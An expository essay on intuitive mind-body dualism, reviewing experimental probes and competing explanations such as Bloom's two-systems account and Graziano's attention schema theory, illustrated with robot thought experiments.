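# Dualist intuitions as a byproduct of separate systems for reasoning about objects and minds

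## What intuitive dualism is and how it is measured

Intuitive dualism is the untaught tendency to treat minds as distinct from bodies, whatever a person believes on reflection. People say "my brain" much as they say "my car", as if they owned it. They easily follow a film in which two characters trade bodies, Kafka's tale of a man who wakes up as an insect, or a ghost story in which a mind carries on without a body. In *Natural-Born Dualists*, Paul Bloom (2004) described the feeling behind such cases as "we feel as if we occupy our bodies." Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, point out that a television commercial with a thinking, talking shoe wouldn't confuse people either, although everyone knows that shoes have no nervous system.

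Philosophical dualism is an explicit claim about what exists. René Descartes held that mind and body are two different substances that act on each other. Many specialists reject this doctrine. David Chalmers (2018) reports in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that in a survey of professional philosophers, 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 27% endorsed some non-physicalist view.

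The general public's stated views are harder to classify. In *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, Forstmann and Burgmer developed a 24-statement questionnaire covering eight philosophical positions, in four studies with 1,074 participants. Participants agreed most with interactionism (Descartes's view), non-reductive physicalism (mental states depend on physical states but do not reduce to them) and mystical monism (mind and matter express a single consciousness). The first two contradict each other. These are group averages, but in earlier work the same researchers also found many individuals who accepted dualist statements without rejecting physicalist ones.

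People who reject dualism outright can still have dualist intuitions. Neuroscientists, most of them physicalists, still write sentences such as "The brain decides when you will experience pain", which treat "you" as separate from the brain. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signaling*, takes that example from Uri Maoz and Liad Mudrik's analysis of research papers and textbooks. In a speeded word-sorting task by Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, even participants who had denied dualism on a questionnaire paired words for the mind more readily with "airy" than with "solid".

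### The sense that consciousness is hard to explain

A person could have dualist intuitions, or hold dualism as a doctrine, without ever being puzzled by consciousness. Chalmers calls the source of that puzzlement the hard problem, the question of why subjective experience accompanies physical processes. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as explaining learning, memory or speech, which scientists solve by finding a mechanism that performs the function. Even if scientists found all those mechanisms, it seems we could still ask why having them feels like anything.

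The meta-problem is the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. Chalmers counts it as, strictly speaking, an easy problem, because saying "consciousness is hard to explain" is behaviour, and scientists can look for its causes. He adds that the explanation should not mention consciousness. Otherwise one could say that people find consciousness puzzling because they notice that it is puzzling, which would bring back the hard problem.

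What a solution has to explain are problem intuitions, Chalmers's term for dispositions to judge that consciousness is specially hard to explain or is not physical. He sorts the central cases into four classes:

- Explanatory intuitions, for example that a full account of someone's behaviour would still leave their consciousness unexplained.
- Metaphysical intuitions, for example that consciousness is not physical.
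- Knowledge intuitions, for example that Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room, learns something when she first sees red.
- Modal intuitions, which concern what is possible, for example that there could be a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person with no consciousness.

Dualist judgments belong to the metaphysical class, but Chalmers observes that most experiments on intuitive dualism ask mainly about the self rather than consciousness, such as whether the self could move between bodies or outlive one. He lists intuitions about the self as related to, but not among, the four central classes. Other experiments ask about memories, beliefs and skills. Few studies test the central intuitions. Chalmers cites one, by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, in which people judged phenomena tied to subjective experience to be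 relatively hard for science to explain.

So the experiments do not measure intuitions about the hard problem directly, and researchers connect the two by inference. In *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, the psychologist Iris Berent (2024) reasons that because the mind seems non-physical and consciousness is a mental state, consciousness should by default seem non-physical too. This is plausible, but someone who thinks a memory is not bodily may still think a toothache is bodily.

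### The three standard probes

People can have dualist intuitions without knowing it, so asking them whether the mind is separate from the body is of limited use. Researchers instead describe a situation in which a body is copied, removed or inspected, and ask what would happen to particular traits.

The replica probe was first used with children. In Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom's *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, five- and six-year-olds met a live hamster and were told that it had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. To give it memories, they showed it a picture, whispered their names to it and tickled it. A machine then appeared to copy the hamster, an illusion created with a second hamster and sleight of hand. The children thought the copy had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories.

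Forstmann and Burgmer turned this into a written thought experiment for 98 adults. In the story, a device scans an object down to the last atom and rebuilds it with a 100% success rate. Scientists use it to copy Jimmy, a laboratory hamster with six physical properties (including a limp and a scar) and six mental ones (including memories of his sister and a fear of the cruel lab intern). Participants rated whether the copy had each property on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Physical properties averaged 5.77 and mental properties 3.91, while ratings of the two kinds did not differ for the original hamster. The mental average is almost at the scale's "undecided" point, so as a group the participants were unsure whether the copy had Jimmy's mental properties, rather than convinced that it lacked them.

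A later experiment in the same series complicates this interpretation. Participants gave fewer dualist answers when the device rebuilt the animal from its own original molecules instead of new ones. A physicalist would have no reason to answer differently, since the molecules are arranged the same way in both cases. Participants seem to have had in mind an essence that stays with the original matter, which is not quite the same as a mind that needs no matter. The replica probe may therefore partly measure the feeling that a copy, however good, is a different individual.

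The afterlife probe tests whether people think the mind continues after the body dies. Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund told young children a story about a mouse killed by an alligator. According to Bloom, the children tended to say that the dead mouse's brain had stopped working and that it would not grow up, but that it still loved its mother.

In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, Berent (2023) gave adults both probes with the same list of 80 traits. Half are epistemic states (thoughts, knowledge and beliefs), such as having a concept of a person, and half are actions and emotions, such as squatting or fear. Participants answer yes or no to whether each trait would emerge in a replica that preserves every aspect of the donor's body and brain, and to whether it would persist after death. In the afterlife version, researchers usually tell participants to assume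 that an afterlife exists. When Berent and Sansiveri (2024) left out this instruction for a group of 20 people in *Davinci the Dualist*, yes answers fell close to zero. Thoughts still had a statistically significant advantage over other traits, but it was about 3 percentage points, compared with 13 in a group that received the instruction.

The brain-scan probe tests whether people expect a mental trait to show up in the brain. In a typical item from Berent and Sansiveri's study, participants read that "John can distinguish between right and wrong" and that he has a brain scan while doing so, then judge whether this will show up in the scan. A consistent physicalist should say yes as readily for thoughts as for anything else, since every mental state involves the brain. The 20 people who answered these items said yes for 34% of the epistemic traits and 58% of the actions and emotions.

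A person might say no to the brain-scan question simply because scanners are crude. Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, defends the probe on the grounds that the brain is part of the body and that answers about scans agree with answers about replicas and the afterlife.

### What counts as a dualist answer

A low figure for thoughts on a single probe is weak evidence of dualism. Participants might simply think that knowledge is easily lost, and so judge it unlikely either to transfer to a replica or to survive death. Berent and Sansiveri instead treat a shift in the answers as the mark of dualism. Participants judge thoughts less likely than other traits to appear in a replica of the body or on a scan, but more likely to persist after the body is gone.

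Berent's study of the 80 traits turns this into a score for each person:

D = (Aₑ − Aₙ) + (Rₙ − Rₑ)

Here A is the share of traits the person says would persist in the afterlife, and R is the share they say would appear in the replica. The letter e marks epistemic traits and n marks the rest. Suppose someone says 50% of epistemic and 40% of other traits survive death, and 30% of epistemic and 60% of other traits appear in the replica. The score is (0.5 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.4. A higher score means the person sees thoughts as less bodily.

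A consistent physicalist, who says yes to every trait in the replica and no to every trait after death, scores 0. So does a consistent follower of Descartes, who gives the opposite answers, because both treat all mental traits alike. The score measures how much less bodily thoughts seem to someone than actions and emotions do, but not how far that person separates the mind as a whole from the body. Forstmann and Burgmer's comparison of memories with limps and scars does measure that wider separation. The same person can count as a dualist under one design but not the other, so it matters which one a result relies on.

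The afterlife result is also less dependable than the replica result. The 240 people in Berent's study were clearly less likely to attribute thoughts than other traits to the replica, but their tendency to attribute thoughts more often to the afterlife was not statistically significant. In her paper on the hard problem, with 60 participants, responses did shift clearly between the replica and afterlife probes.

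Dualist answers are always a matter of degree, and people's ideas about spirits include many exceptions, such as ghosts and ancestors who need food and drink. In *How to tell a dualist?*, Berent explains these mixtures by treating intuitive dualism as a violable constraint, a pull that competing assumptions can overpower. This is reasonable as psychology, but it makes the claim harder to refute, since any exception can be attributed to a competing assumption. A better test is to predict in advance where the pull should be stronger or weaker.

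### Two explanations that predict the same intuition

Bloom's two-systems account explains intuitive dualism as a byproduct of having separate systems for reasoning about objects and about minds. He thinks babies start life with both systems, and that people end up seeing a world of bodies and souls because the two systems are distinct. A byproduct is a trait that was not itself selected for but follows from others that were. For example, blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen in it, and the colour need not serve any purpose. Dualism likewise need not ever have helped anyone survive.

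The self-model account explains dualist intuitions by how the brain represents itself. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control attention but leaves out the physical machinery. People whose judgments draw on that model will describe something immaterial, so on this account too, dualist judgments are a side effect of something useful.

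Mazor discusses Bloom's and Graziano's explanations of dualism alongside two others. One is the anthropologist Ernest Becker's view that belief in a soul relieves the fear of death. The other is Mazor's own proposal that dualist beliefs spread because expressing them is advantageous. Children might also learn dualism from stories, religion and language. Bloom grants that this explanation is reasonable but argues against it.

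The two-systems and self-model accounts both predict that the dualist intuition is common, needs no teaching and persists in people who know some neuroscience. Nearly everyone has to deal with both objects and people, and if Graziano is right, nearly every human brain has a rough model of its own attention. Evidence of these features may count against other explanations, but it supports both accounts about equally. People who lack the intuition do not help much in choosing between the two either. Chalmers notes that an inclination towards dualism can be outweighed by reasons for physicalism, and a defender of either account can say that this is what happened.

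Telling the accounts apart requires cases where reasoning about other minds and modelling one's own mind vary independently. If the two-systems account is right, the intuition should be stronger in people who reason more readily about others' beliefs and desires, and it should apply to the mental states that are most useful for explaining others' behaviour. If the self-model account is right, the intuition should apply to whatever the brain's model of itself leaves most unexplained, and a machine with a similarly crude self-model might share it without needing to understand anyone else.

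The standard probes are not neutral between the two-systems account and the self-model account, because they ask participants to reason from the outside about someone else, such as Jimmy the hamster, John in the scanner or the alligator's mouse. This is the kind of thinking the two-systems account is about. A defender of the self-model account could answer that people extend their picture of their own mind to others, but a yes or no about John's scan cannot show whether they do.

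## The two-systems account: dualism from separate reasoning about objects and minds

Bloom's explanation of intuitive dualism begins with what babies understand about objects and people before anyone can tell them about souls. In their first year, babies expect unsupported objects to fall, hidden objects to go on existing, and people to pursue goals. In *Is God an Accident?*, Bloom (2005) compares these two kinds of understanding to "two distinct computers in a baby's brain", each running its own program. The program for objects is intuitive physics, people's early-developing expectations about solid objects, such as that they move only when touched. The program for people is theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by beliefs, desires and other mental states.

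He thinks the two systems are separate because they evolved at different times to solve different problems. Many species share our understanding of the physical world, while our social understanding is recent and may in some respects be unique to humans. He also points to autism, describing children with the condition as having trouble understanding other minds but understanding objects perfectly well.

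Each system does its own job well, and dualism comes from having both. In *Therefore I Am*, a chapter of his book *Descartes' Baby* (2004), Bloom writes that people see the world in terms of bodies and in terms of souls, and that the idea that the two are separate follows directly. By 2007 he was making the stronger claims that dualism is an evolutionary accident and that the two systems have incommensurable outputs, meaning that people cannot express one system's output in the other's terms.

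Bloom uses "accident" to mean a byproduct, and he prefers this explanation to the view that people believe in souls for comfort. Following the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, he observes that people don't usually get comfort from things they don't already believe. A hungry person can't cheer himself up by believing that he has just had a large meal. Heaven can console only someone who already finds life after death believable, so the comfort it gives doesn't explain why people find it believable. The argument works well against comfort as the source of the intuition, though comfort might still help the belief spread once people have it.

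Bloom acknowledges a gap in his reasoning, since children might understand both bodies and souls without thinking of them as separate. He therefore offers evidence that young children do separate them, including the story of the dead mouse that still loved its mother. He also describes a bedtime argument with his six-year-old son, Max, who agreed that the brain does the seeing, hearing and problem-solving, but denied that it does the dreaming or loves his brother. Max said he did those things himself, though his brain might help. Bloom concludes that children see the brain as a tool the person uses, rather like a calculator.

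This is decent evidence that children are dualists, or something close to it, but a child who had learned dualism from stories could give the same answers. To show that the two systems are responsible, Bloom needs to explain how having two ways of understanding leads people to believe in two kinds of thing. Researchers have proposed several explanations. The systems may give conflicting accounts of the same event, or their concepts may not translate into each other. The important division may instead be between fast, automatic judgments about who is conscious and slow reasoning about brains.

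### A hand reaches for a cup

Suppose Anna reaches for a cup of coffee. Berent and Sansiveri use a case like this to set out how they understand Bloom's proposal.

A hand is solid and has clear edges, so an onlooker should expect it to behave like other objects, which stay at rest until another object touches them. But when Anna reaches for a cup, nothing outside her body pushes her hand. Her arm moves it, but this only raises the same puzzle about her body as a whole. The onlooker uses theory of mind to explain the movement, inferring that Anna wants coffee and believes there is some in the cup. This explains how a solid object moved without citing contact with another object.

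Berent thinks the mismatch produces an unconscious tension. People relieve it by assuming that the mental states behind the movement aren't physical. This lets them keep believing that physical things move only on contact, since that rule doesn't apply to minds.

Berent and Sansiveri draw three predictions from this account. Watching someone act should engage both systems at once, the systems should conflict, and people with a weaker theory of mind should be less dualist. They cite support for all three, including a brain-imaging study by Anthony Jack and colleagues in which activity in the networks for the two kinds of reasoning was negatively correlated.

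The first two predictions are somewhat hard to reconcile. If thinking about minds suppresses thinking about mechanisms, people may seldom have both explanations of Anna's movement in mind at once, so there would be less tension to relieve. The suppression could prevent a conflict rather than be a sign of one. Both predictions could hold if, for example, seeing a body engages part of the system for objects while the rest stays inactive, but someone would have to show that this happens.

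Bloom says little about conflict in his early statements. He writes that when we see a person as a body and as a soul, "both stances coexist pleasantly enough in the normal course of things." He also reports, from contested work with Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn, that five-month-olds don't expect people to obey constraints such as solidity and gravity. If that is right, infants don't treat a hand as an object, so its movement can't surprise them. The clash could begin only later, when children realise that people are solid too, and by then they would already have been dualists for some time. Berent's version therefore adds a step that Bloom left out, and it could be wrong even if he is right that separate systems lie behind dualism.

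The account is also a little unclear about what people conclude from the clash. They might conclude only that the rules for objects don't apply to minds, or they might go further and think of minds as the opposite of objects, as something ethereal. Berent and Sansiveri tested both possibilities with their word-sorting task. In the first experiment, 32 students saw a word with a pair of labels, such as "body" and "object", and had to decide quickly whether the word belonged under either label. The mind words all named epistemic states, such as "knowledge" and "ideas". Students sorted body words faster and more accurately when the other label was "object" than when it was "stuff" (things like water and sand, which have no fixed boundaries). For mind words, the second label made no difference. That fits the more modest conclusion, that people don't think of minds as bounded objects or as their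 opposite.

The later experiments, in which people linked mind words with "airy", fit the stronger conclusion. But that link could easily come from ordinary talk about spirits, and Berent and Sansiveri say their experiments do not test where dualism comes from.

### Concepts with no translation

The two systems might also produce dualism without conflicting, because nothing connects them. Chalmers traces an early form of this idea to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who suggested in 1974 that people use two kinds of imagination. To imagine a physical thing, such as a brain full of firing neurons, they use perceptual imagination and picture it as if looking at it. To imagine a pain, they use sympathetic imagination and put themselves into a state somewhat like the pain. Since people can do either without the other, they can easily imagine the working brain and leave out the pain. Zombies would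 then seem possible because of how imagination works, whether or not they really are.

In *The genuine problem of consciousness*, Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff base a fuller explanation on the same sort of independence. They illustrate it with a thought experiment Jack had used in earlier work with Tim Shallice, about a robot named René after Descartes.

René is a robot who lives among complicated objects and other robots very like himself. His designers want him to form his own concepts from experience, and they split his processing into two systems to make learning easier. One handles the physical world and mechanical reasoning, so that René can get around and use what he finds. The other handles the robots he meets and his own internal states, though he has only limited information about his own workings.

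René develops elaborate concepts in both systems, but he cannot relate one set to the other because the systems process different information for different purposes. He can recognise and classify many of his internal states, but not in the terms he would use for a lever or a pump. When he thinks about robots and then about objects, they seem to exist in different worlds, and he is inclined to believe that they do.

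René could be persuaded that his internal states are physical and still have very little idea how that could be true. Nagel thought that human physicalists are in this position today. He compared them to a pre-Socratic philosopher who is told that matter is energy. The philosopher might believe it, but he would have no idea what makes it true.

Jack and colleagues think that our position is worse than the Greek's. Learning modern physics would clear up his mystery, because matter and energy belong to one network of concepts that people use to make sense of the external world. Concepts of minds and concepts of mechanisms seem to belong to different networks that rest on different information. People apply mental concepts partly by using what they can tell from the inside about their own perceptions, thoughts and feelings, which is information that modern science does not use. So more theory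 might not be enough to connect the networks.

Jack and colleagues think scientists will probably find a smooth translation between different types of pain and the mechanisms behind them, but they can't see how any mechanistic account could express that pain is bad. This example is weaker than it looks, because a complete account of who took what from whom would not express that theft is wrong either, and people don't feel that theft must therefore involve something non-physical. The badness of pain may be hard to capture because values in general are hard to capture in descriptions, in which case it doesn't tell us much about minds in particular.

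Jack and colleagues conclude that the mind-body problem is about two types of thinking, although it appears to be about two types of thing. They compare searching for the biological basis of consciousness to searching for the biological basis of beauty. A thing's physical structure makes it beautiful, but to understand why anyone finds it beautiful, we have to study the person looking at it.

### René already has a self-model

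The story depends on both jobs of René's second system, which Jack and colleagues call social interaction and self-representation. The system controls how René deals with other robots. It also models how outside conditions affect his internal states and how those states limit what he can do, which helps him plan. His designers gave both jobs to one system because René resembles the other robots, so he can use his model of himself as a rough model of them, and vice versa. The self-model also helps him see how he comes across to others and influence their impressions by telling stories about why he acted as he did.

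The two-systems account therefore also relies on the robot René having an incomplete model of himself. If René had only his mechanical reasoning and this self-model, with no other robots around, he would still have internal states that he could recognise but not describe in mechanical terms. He should still be inclined to think of them as separate from the physical world, even though reasoning about other minds had played no part. If there were other robots but he had no self-model, he would explain their behaviour by beliefs and desires and might well put them in a different category from levers, but he would have no view of his own inner life that could seem non-physical.

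The solitary René is the case that matters for choosing between the explanations, because a defender of the self-model account could use him unchanged. The two-systems account adds that there is no translation between the two systems. Suppose his designers let René see much more of his inner workings, but only in the terms of the second system. He would know a lot more about himself but would be no closer to connecting any of it with levers and pumps. Suppose instead that they kept his self-model crude but wrote it in mechanical terms, so that he thought of himself as a box with a motor in it. The model would be bad, but it probably wouldn't make him a dualist. If that's right, dualism depends on the terms in which René models himself, and a simple or incomplete model is not enough to produce it.

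Jack and colleagues believe that humans are built much like René. They cite evidence that similar brain regions are active when people think about themselves and about others, and that these regions differ from those active in problem-solving and attention to the external world. If they are right, it will be hard to find people in whom one of René's two jobs varies without the other, and such people would best distinguish the two accounts.

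### Fast detection and slow reasoning

A third proposal instead divides fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism* (2011), Fiala, Arico and Nichols apply this dual-process model to how people decide that something is conscious. They present it as an important part of the explanation of why no physical account of consciousness seems adequate.

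All three also helped develop a related proposal about the fast part, the AGENCY model, which Arico, Fiala and colleagues present in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*. According to the model, a few simple features, including eyes, a distinctive way of moving and interactive behaviour, are enough to make people automatically inclined to see something as conscious. To test this, the researchers had people respond quickly to pairings of things, such as insects, with mental properties. Participants attributed conscious states only to the kinds of thing that typically have these features, and they took longer when they denied that such a thing was conscious. The delay is what one would expect if they first had to overcome an automatic inclination to say yes.

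This could make the brain a puzzling place to look for consciousness. Anna has eyes, moves about and answers when someone speaks to her, and these cues trigger an automatic sense that somebody is there. A scan of her brain has none of them. A neuroscientist may conclude, by slow and sound reasoning, that the scan shows Anna's toothache, but the image doesn't trigger the same automatic sense. More detail wouldn't help, because the automatic judgment doesn't depend on facts about neurons, so even a complete explanation would still feel incomplete.

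The reaction times support the first half of this account, that certain features trigger the judgment. They don't show that physical explanations are unsatisfying because they lack a trigger. If that were the reason, adding cartoon eyes to a diagram of the brain should make physicalism feel a little more plausible. An experiment like this could separate the proposal from the others. The model also explains less about the first-person case. People don't need to see eyes or movement to know about their own toothaches, which are just as puzzling as Anna's. Chalmers describes the proposal as one of conflicting verdicts from a fast system and a slow one. He says he is sceptical but doesn't explain why.

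The proposal explains a dualist intuition by two kinds of thinking, quick judgment and slower reasoning, rather than by separate systems for objects and minds. Someone could have a single system for both and still make quick judgments that their slower reasoning fails to match. The proposal therefore fits the two-systems account only loosely, and evidence that people reason separately about objects and minds would do little to support it.

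### The phenomenal stance

Theory of mind covers different kinds of thinking, and the division between objects and minds may be sharper for some of them than for others. Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack argue that we think about minds in two ways. As Jack and colleagues summarise it, in the intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we see something as an agent whose behaviour depends on what it believes and wants. In the phenomenal stance, we see it as a conscious being with feelings. They contrast both with the physical stance, in which we see it as a mechanism. The intentional stance helps us to cooperate and compete with others, while the phenomenal stance has a special role in social bonding and moral thinking.

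Robbins and Jack claim the physical stance clashes most with the phenomenal stance. People switch between the physical and intentional stances without much trouble. They say a computer is trying to print, or decided to erase a document, while knowing it is a machine. They find it harder to see the same thing as both a mechanism and a being that feels. Jack and colleagues think this extra tension helps explain why consciousness seems an especially hard part of the mind-body problem.

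They also connect it to cruelty, citing Bloom's observation that groups who persecute a minority often describe its members as dirty, and stress their bodies, before denying that they are conscious, feeling beings. Bloom explains this by disgust, which evolved to keep us away from things like bad meat and leads us to see a person only as a body. He also notes that getting people to take someone's perspective makes them care more about that person. Together, these examples suggest that attending to a body can crowd out attention to feelings, and vice versa. But they don't show that attending to beliefs is any different, which is the new part of the claim.

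The computer example is weak support for this claim. Someone who says that a printer is refusing to cooperate may be using a figure of speech. People also say that an old car is unhappy in cold weather, and nobody concludes from this that the phenomenal stance is easy to combine with the physical one. A fairer test would use a person rather than a machine, and ask whether people find it easier to think about her brain while thinking about her beliefs than while thinking about her pain.

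If Robbins and Jack are right, the story about Anna's hand has a problem. We use the intentional stance to reason about states like her desire for coffee and her belief about the cup, so Berent locates the clash in states that Robbins and Jack say fit fairly comfortably with a physical view. Berent's version is naturally suited to explain why thoughts would seem the least physical mental states, while Robbins and Jack's is suited to explain why feelings would. Chalmers's objection that beliefs seem much less mysterious than experiences counts against Berent's version.

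### Why two ways of thinking should produce two kinds of thing

Descartes argued that since he could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking, the soul does not need the body to exist. *Therefore I Am* notes that many philosophers have replied that being able to imagine two things apart does not make them separable. For example, a person can imagine a loud noise in a vacuum, even though sound cannot exist there.

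That objection is to an argument for dualism, but the two-systems account faces a similar difficulty as a psychological theory, because it has to explain why ordinary people are tempted to make the same leap. People have other specialised abilities that don't lead to a similar leap. Bloom describes five-month-olds who seem to know that one object and another object make two, and newborns who would rather look at faces than at anything else. Yet nobody grows up feeling that a friend's face is one thing and the front of her head is another. Some philosophers do think that numbers are non-physical, but most people don't wonder how the number two is connected to a pair of shoes.

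Some philosophers offer a related explanation, that people wrongly infer that consciousness can't be a brain state because thinking about consciousness is so different from thinking about brain states. Chalmers objects that this is uncharitable, since philosophers usually avoid this kind of mistake quite easily, and he cites Pär Sundström's objection that the explanation would predict far too many errors. A person can easily accept that pain is his brother's least favourite state, although thinking about pain is very different from thinking about his brother's preferences. So a difference in how people think about two things is not, in general, enough to make them seem like different things.

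The conflict version has an answer to this. The systems for number and for objects never conflict, since a person who counts the cups on a table is counting the same cups that her intuitive physics represents as solid. A face is also a solid thing with a place in space, however specialised the ability to recognise it. But intuitive physics and theory of mind both apply to Anna's moving hand, and they suggest incompatible causes for its movement. Separate systems should make people believe in separate kinds of thing only where the systems conflict about the same event. This explains why minds would be a special case, which is an advantage over simply saying that the systems are distinct.

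Still, dualism is only one way to resolve the disagreement, and not obviously the best. People could decide instead that some objects can move themselves. They seem to do this with cars and wind-up toys, which start moving without a visible push. Nobody thinks these have souls, and people assume there is some mechanism inside. Berent needs to explain why onlookers don't make the same assumption about Anna. Perhaps they don't look for a hidden mechanism because they have already found a cause using theory of mind. That's plausible, but it adds to the account, and it suggests that having a ready explanation in mental terms matters more than the violation of intuitive physics.

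Making the desire non-physical also doesn't remove the violation. If objects move only when other objects touch them, a non-physical desire is even less able to move a hand than a physical one, since it has nothing to touch the hand with. Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed Descartes on this difficulty in their letters. A defender can say that tacit reasoning needn't be consistent, and that people treat minds as an exception without asking how minds move bodies. That may be so, but it doesn't really resolve the conflict, and it makes it less clear why people would arrive at this particular answer so reliably.

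The explanation is also limited to mental states that cause movement. Anna's wish for coffee moves her hand, but the particular look of the red cup, the kind of thing that people who worry about the hard problem have in mind, doesn't seem to move anything. To explain why that look seems non-physical, the conflict version must add that people first come to think of minds as non-physical because of their role in action, and then extend this to everything they count as mental. Berent relies on a similar extension in her inference from minds in general to consciousness. If she is right, the look of red should seem non-physical only to the extent that people group it with thoughts and wishes.

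The version without translation has a different reply to the examples of number and faces, and it covers sensations better. People learn about number, faces and objects by looking at the world, so what they learn about one can correct and add to what they learn about the others. They learn about their own pains and colour experiences from the inside, as Jack and colleagues emphasise, and can't compare what they find there with a brain scan in the same way. On this reply, though, private and partial access is what sets minds apart from numbers and faces. René had this access too, through the half of his second system that modelled himself.

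## The self-model account: dualism from a simplified picture of one's own mind

The robot René could not connect his inner states with levers and pumps, partly because he had little information about his own workings. On the self-model account, this lack of information is the main cause of intuitive dualism, since the brain's model of itself leaves out the physical machinery.

Chalmers thinks that any intelligent system needs some model of its own states. For example, if a system has judged that it is in danger, it helps to represent that it has made that judgment. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) gives an engineering reason for such models, which is that a controller works better if it has a model of the thing it controls. His main example is the arm schema, the brain's model of the arm. It represents the arm's shape, joints and position, so a woman with her eyes closed can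 report that her arm is in the air. It leaves out muscles and blood vessels, because she doesn't need to know about them to pick up a cup. The model can also be wrong. People who have lost an arm often still feel a phantom one.

Models also limit what people can report. Graziano points out that nobody can introspect on the complicated pattern of blood flow in the brain, because the brain doesn't seem to turn that pattern into information that reaches thought and speech. He applies the same reasoning to experience. If a man says that he is having an experience of red, his brain must contain information that represents him as having one. The task is then to find out what that information represents and why it is useful.

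A simplified model doesn't always make a thing seem immaterial. The arm schema leaves out almost all of the arm's anatomy, yet people still think of their arms as solid objects. So the self-model account has to explain what is special about the model of the mind, and its main versions explain this differently.

### The headless woman

The simplest version relies only on what introspection leaves out. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared dualism to an illusion in which a sheet hides a woman's head. The audience doesn't see that she has a head, and comes to think it sees that she has none. Armstrong suggested that people make the same mistake when they introspect. They don't notice that consciousness is a brain process, and they end up thinking they notice that it isn't one. In 1655 Thomas Hobbes had similarly criticized certain metaphysicians for inferring that thinking needs no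 body from their ability to consider thinking without considering the body.

The account relies on introspective opacity, the idea that people can't detect the physical mechanisms of their mental states by introspection. This is hard to dispute. Aristotle thought the heart was the organ of sensation, and he didn't discover his mistake by introspecting. Chalmers notes that a dualist can accept opacity too, since it concerns only physical mechanisms.

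The step from not noticing something to noticing its absence is doubtful. Chalmers observes that we don't usually make it. When one person's head blocks your view of another's, the second person doesn't look headless. Something about the staging of the illusion must make the woman look headless, and something about introspection must likewise make consciousness seem non-physical. The other two versions of the account are attempts to identify that feature of introspection.

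### Colours in the world and qualities in the mind

Derk Pereboom's version starts from colour. Surfaces reflect light in complicated mixtures of wavelengths, and the visual system has very little information about the physical properties responsible. It still needs to mark which objects are alike, but recording each similarity and difference separately would be inefficient. Chalmers describes a simpler solution, in which the system treats objects as having a new set of basic qualities, the colours, and assigns the same quality to objects that affect it in the same way. Three scales are enough, running from red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to bright. Because the system represents these scales separately from size and position, colours seem to be something beyond an object's physical properties. The system would work even if no object had these qualities, which the philosopher Richard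 Hall calls "dummy properties".

Introspection may treat mental states in the same way. The brain has to keep track of which of its states are alike but has no access to the neurons involved, so it represents each state as having a simple quality of its own, such as the painfulness of a pain. Pereboom calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis and defends it as an open possibility without endorsing it.

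This version improves on Armstrong's because it adds positive evidence for dualism. A woman who introspects on her toothache finds no neurons, but she does find a quality that doesn't match any physical property she has heard of, which gives her some reason to think the toothache isn't physical.

However, many philosophers now doubt that introspection finds special inner qualities at all. When people look at a lawn, the green seems to belong to the grass, and all they find in themselves is that they are aware of it. If that's right, vision has already supplied the green, and introspection doesn't need a second set of qualities. Chalmers therefore suggests that introspection also simplifies a relation. A person who sees a lawn stands in a complicated causal relation to it, involving light, eyes and a great deal of neural processing. Her model of herself represents this as a simple, unanalysed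 relation of seeing, or of being aware. He calls the idea about qualities primitive quality attribution and the idea about relations primitive relation attribution, and he thinks they may work best together.

### Awareness as a model of attention

Graziano's attention schema theory is the best-developed account of a relation simplified in this way. In neuroscience, attention is a process in which the brain strengthens signals for some representations and weakens those for their competitors, giving the strengthened ones more influence on the rest of the brain. Graziano calls the brain's model of this process the attention schema, and he thinks people draw on it when they talk about their awareness.

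In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) explains what the model would contain by asking the reader to imagine a full textbook description of attention and remove everything the brain has no use for, including neurons, synapses, pathways and the technical distinctions between types of attention. The remaining description is of something inside a person that can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Whatever it takes hold of becomes vivid, and the person can react to it and remember it. The description leaves out what this thing is made of.

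The stripping exercise partly answers Chalmers's complaint, made a year earlier, that Graziano's 2013 book describes awareness as "ethereal" without really explaining why the brain would represent it that way. The brain's model of attention is ethereal because directing attention doesn't require knowing about synapses.

Graziano chose attention because reports of awareness follow it closely. A driver who says she never saw a road sign was almost certainly not attending to it. Researchers can separate the two only with difficulty, for example by using very faint images or testing patients with brain damage. According to Graziano, these experiments have shown attention without awareness but have not convincingly shown awareness without attention.

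Chalmers isn't sure that awareness is a simplified model of attention, because people seem to be aware of many things they aren't attending to. He would rather call it a simplified model of perception, or of mental representation in general. Graziano replies that Chalmers is using the everyday sense of attention, a single narrow focus. In the scientific sense, attention can spread and divide, so someone who is dimly aware of traffic outside is attending to it a little. The brain also represents many things that people never report being aware of.

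This is a good defence of the link between awareness and attention, but weaker support for the schema. Awareness would also follow attention if attention produced it directly and the brain had no model of attention. Graziano's argument for the schema is the earlier one, that people can report only what their brains represent.

### A robot looks at a red square

Graziano and Webb's *Understanding Consciousness by Building It* introduces the theory by working out how to build a machine with awareness. Chalmers also illustrates his proposal with a machine, an imaginary robot that sees a red square. Working through the robot example shows how far a self-model takes a system towards dualism.

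Suppose the robot's camera produces a grid of numbers. A vision program finds four straight edges in the numbers and stores a description of a red square two metres ahead. Because a blue ball is nearby, another program strengthens the signals from the square and weakens those from the ball, so only information about the square reaches the programs that control planning and speech. The robot can now report that there is a red square.

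The robot needs a record of its own state to report that it sees a square. The record would also help it decide whether it has enough information about the square to act or should look again. The robot's designers keep the record short, with one entry for the robot, one for the square, and a single relation, "sees", between them.

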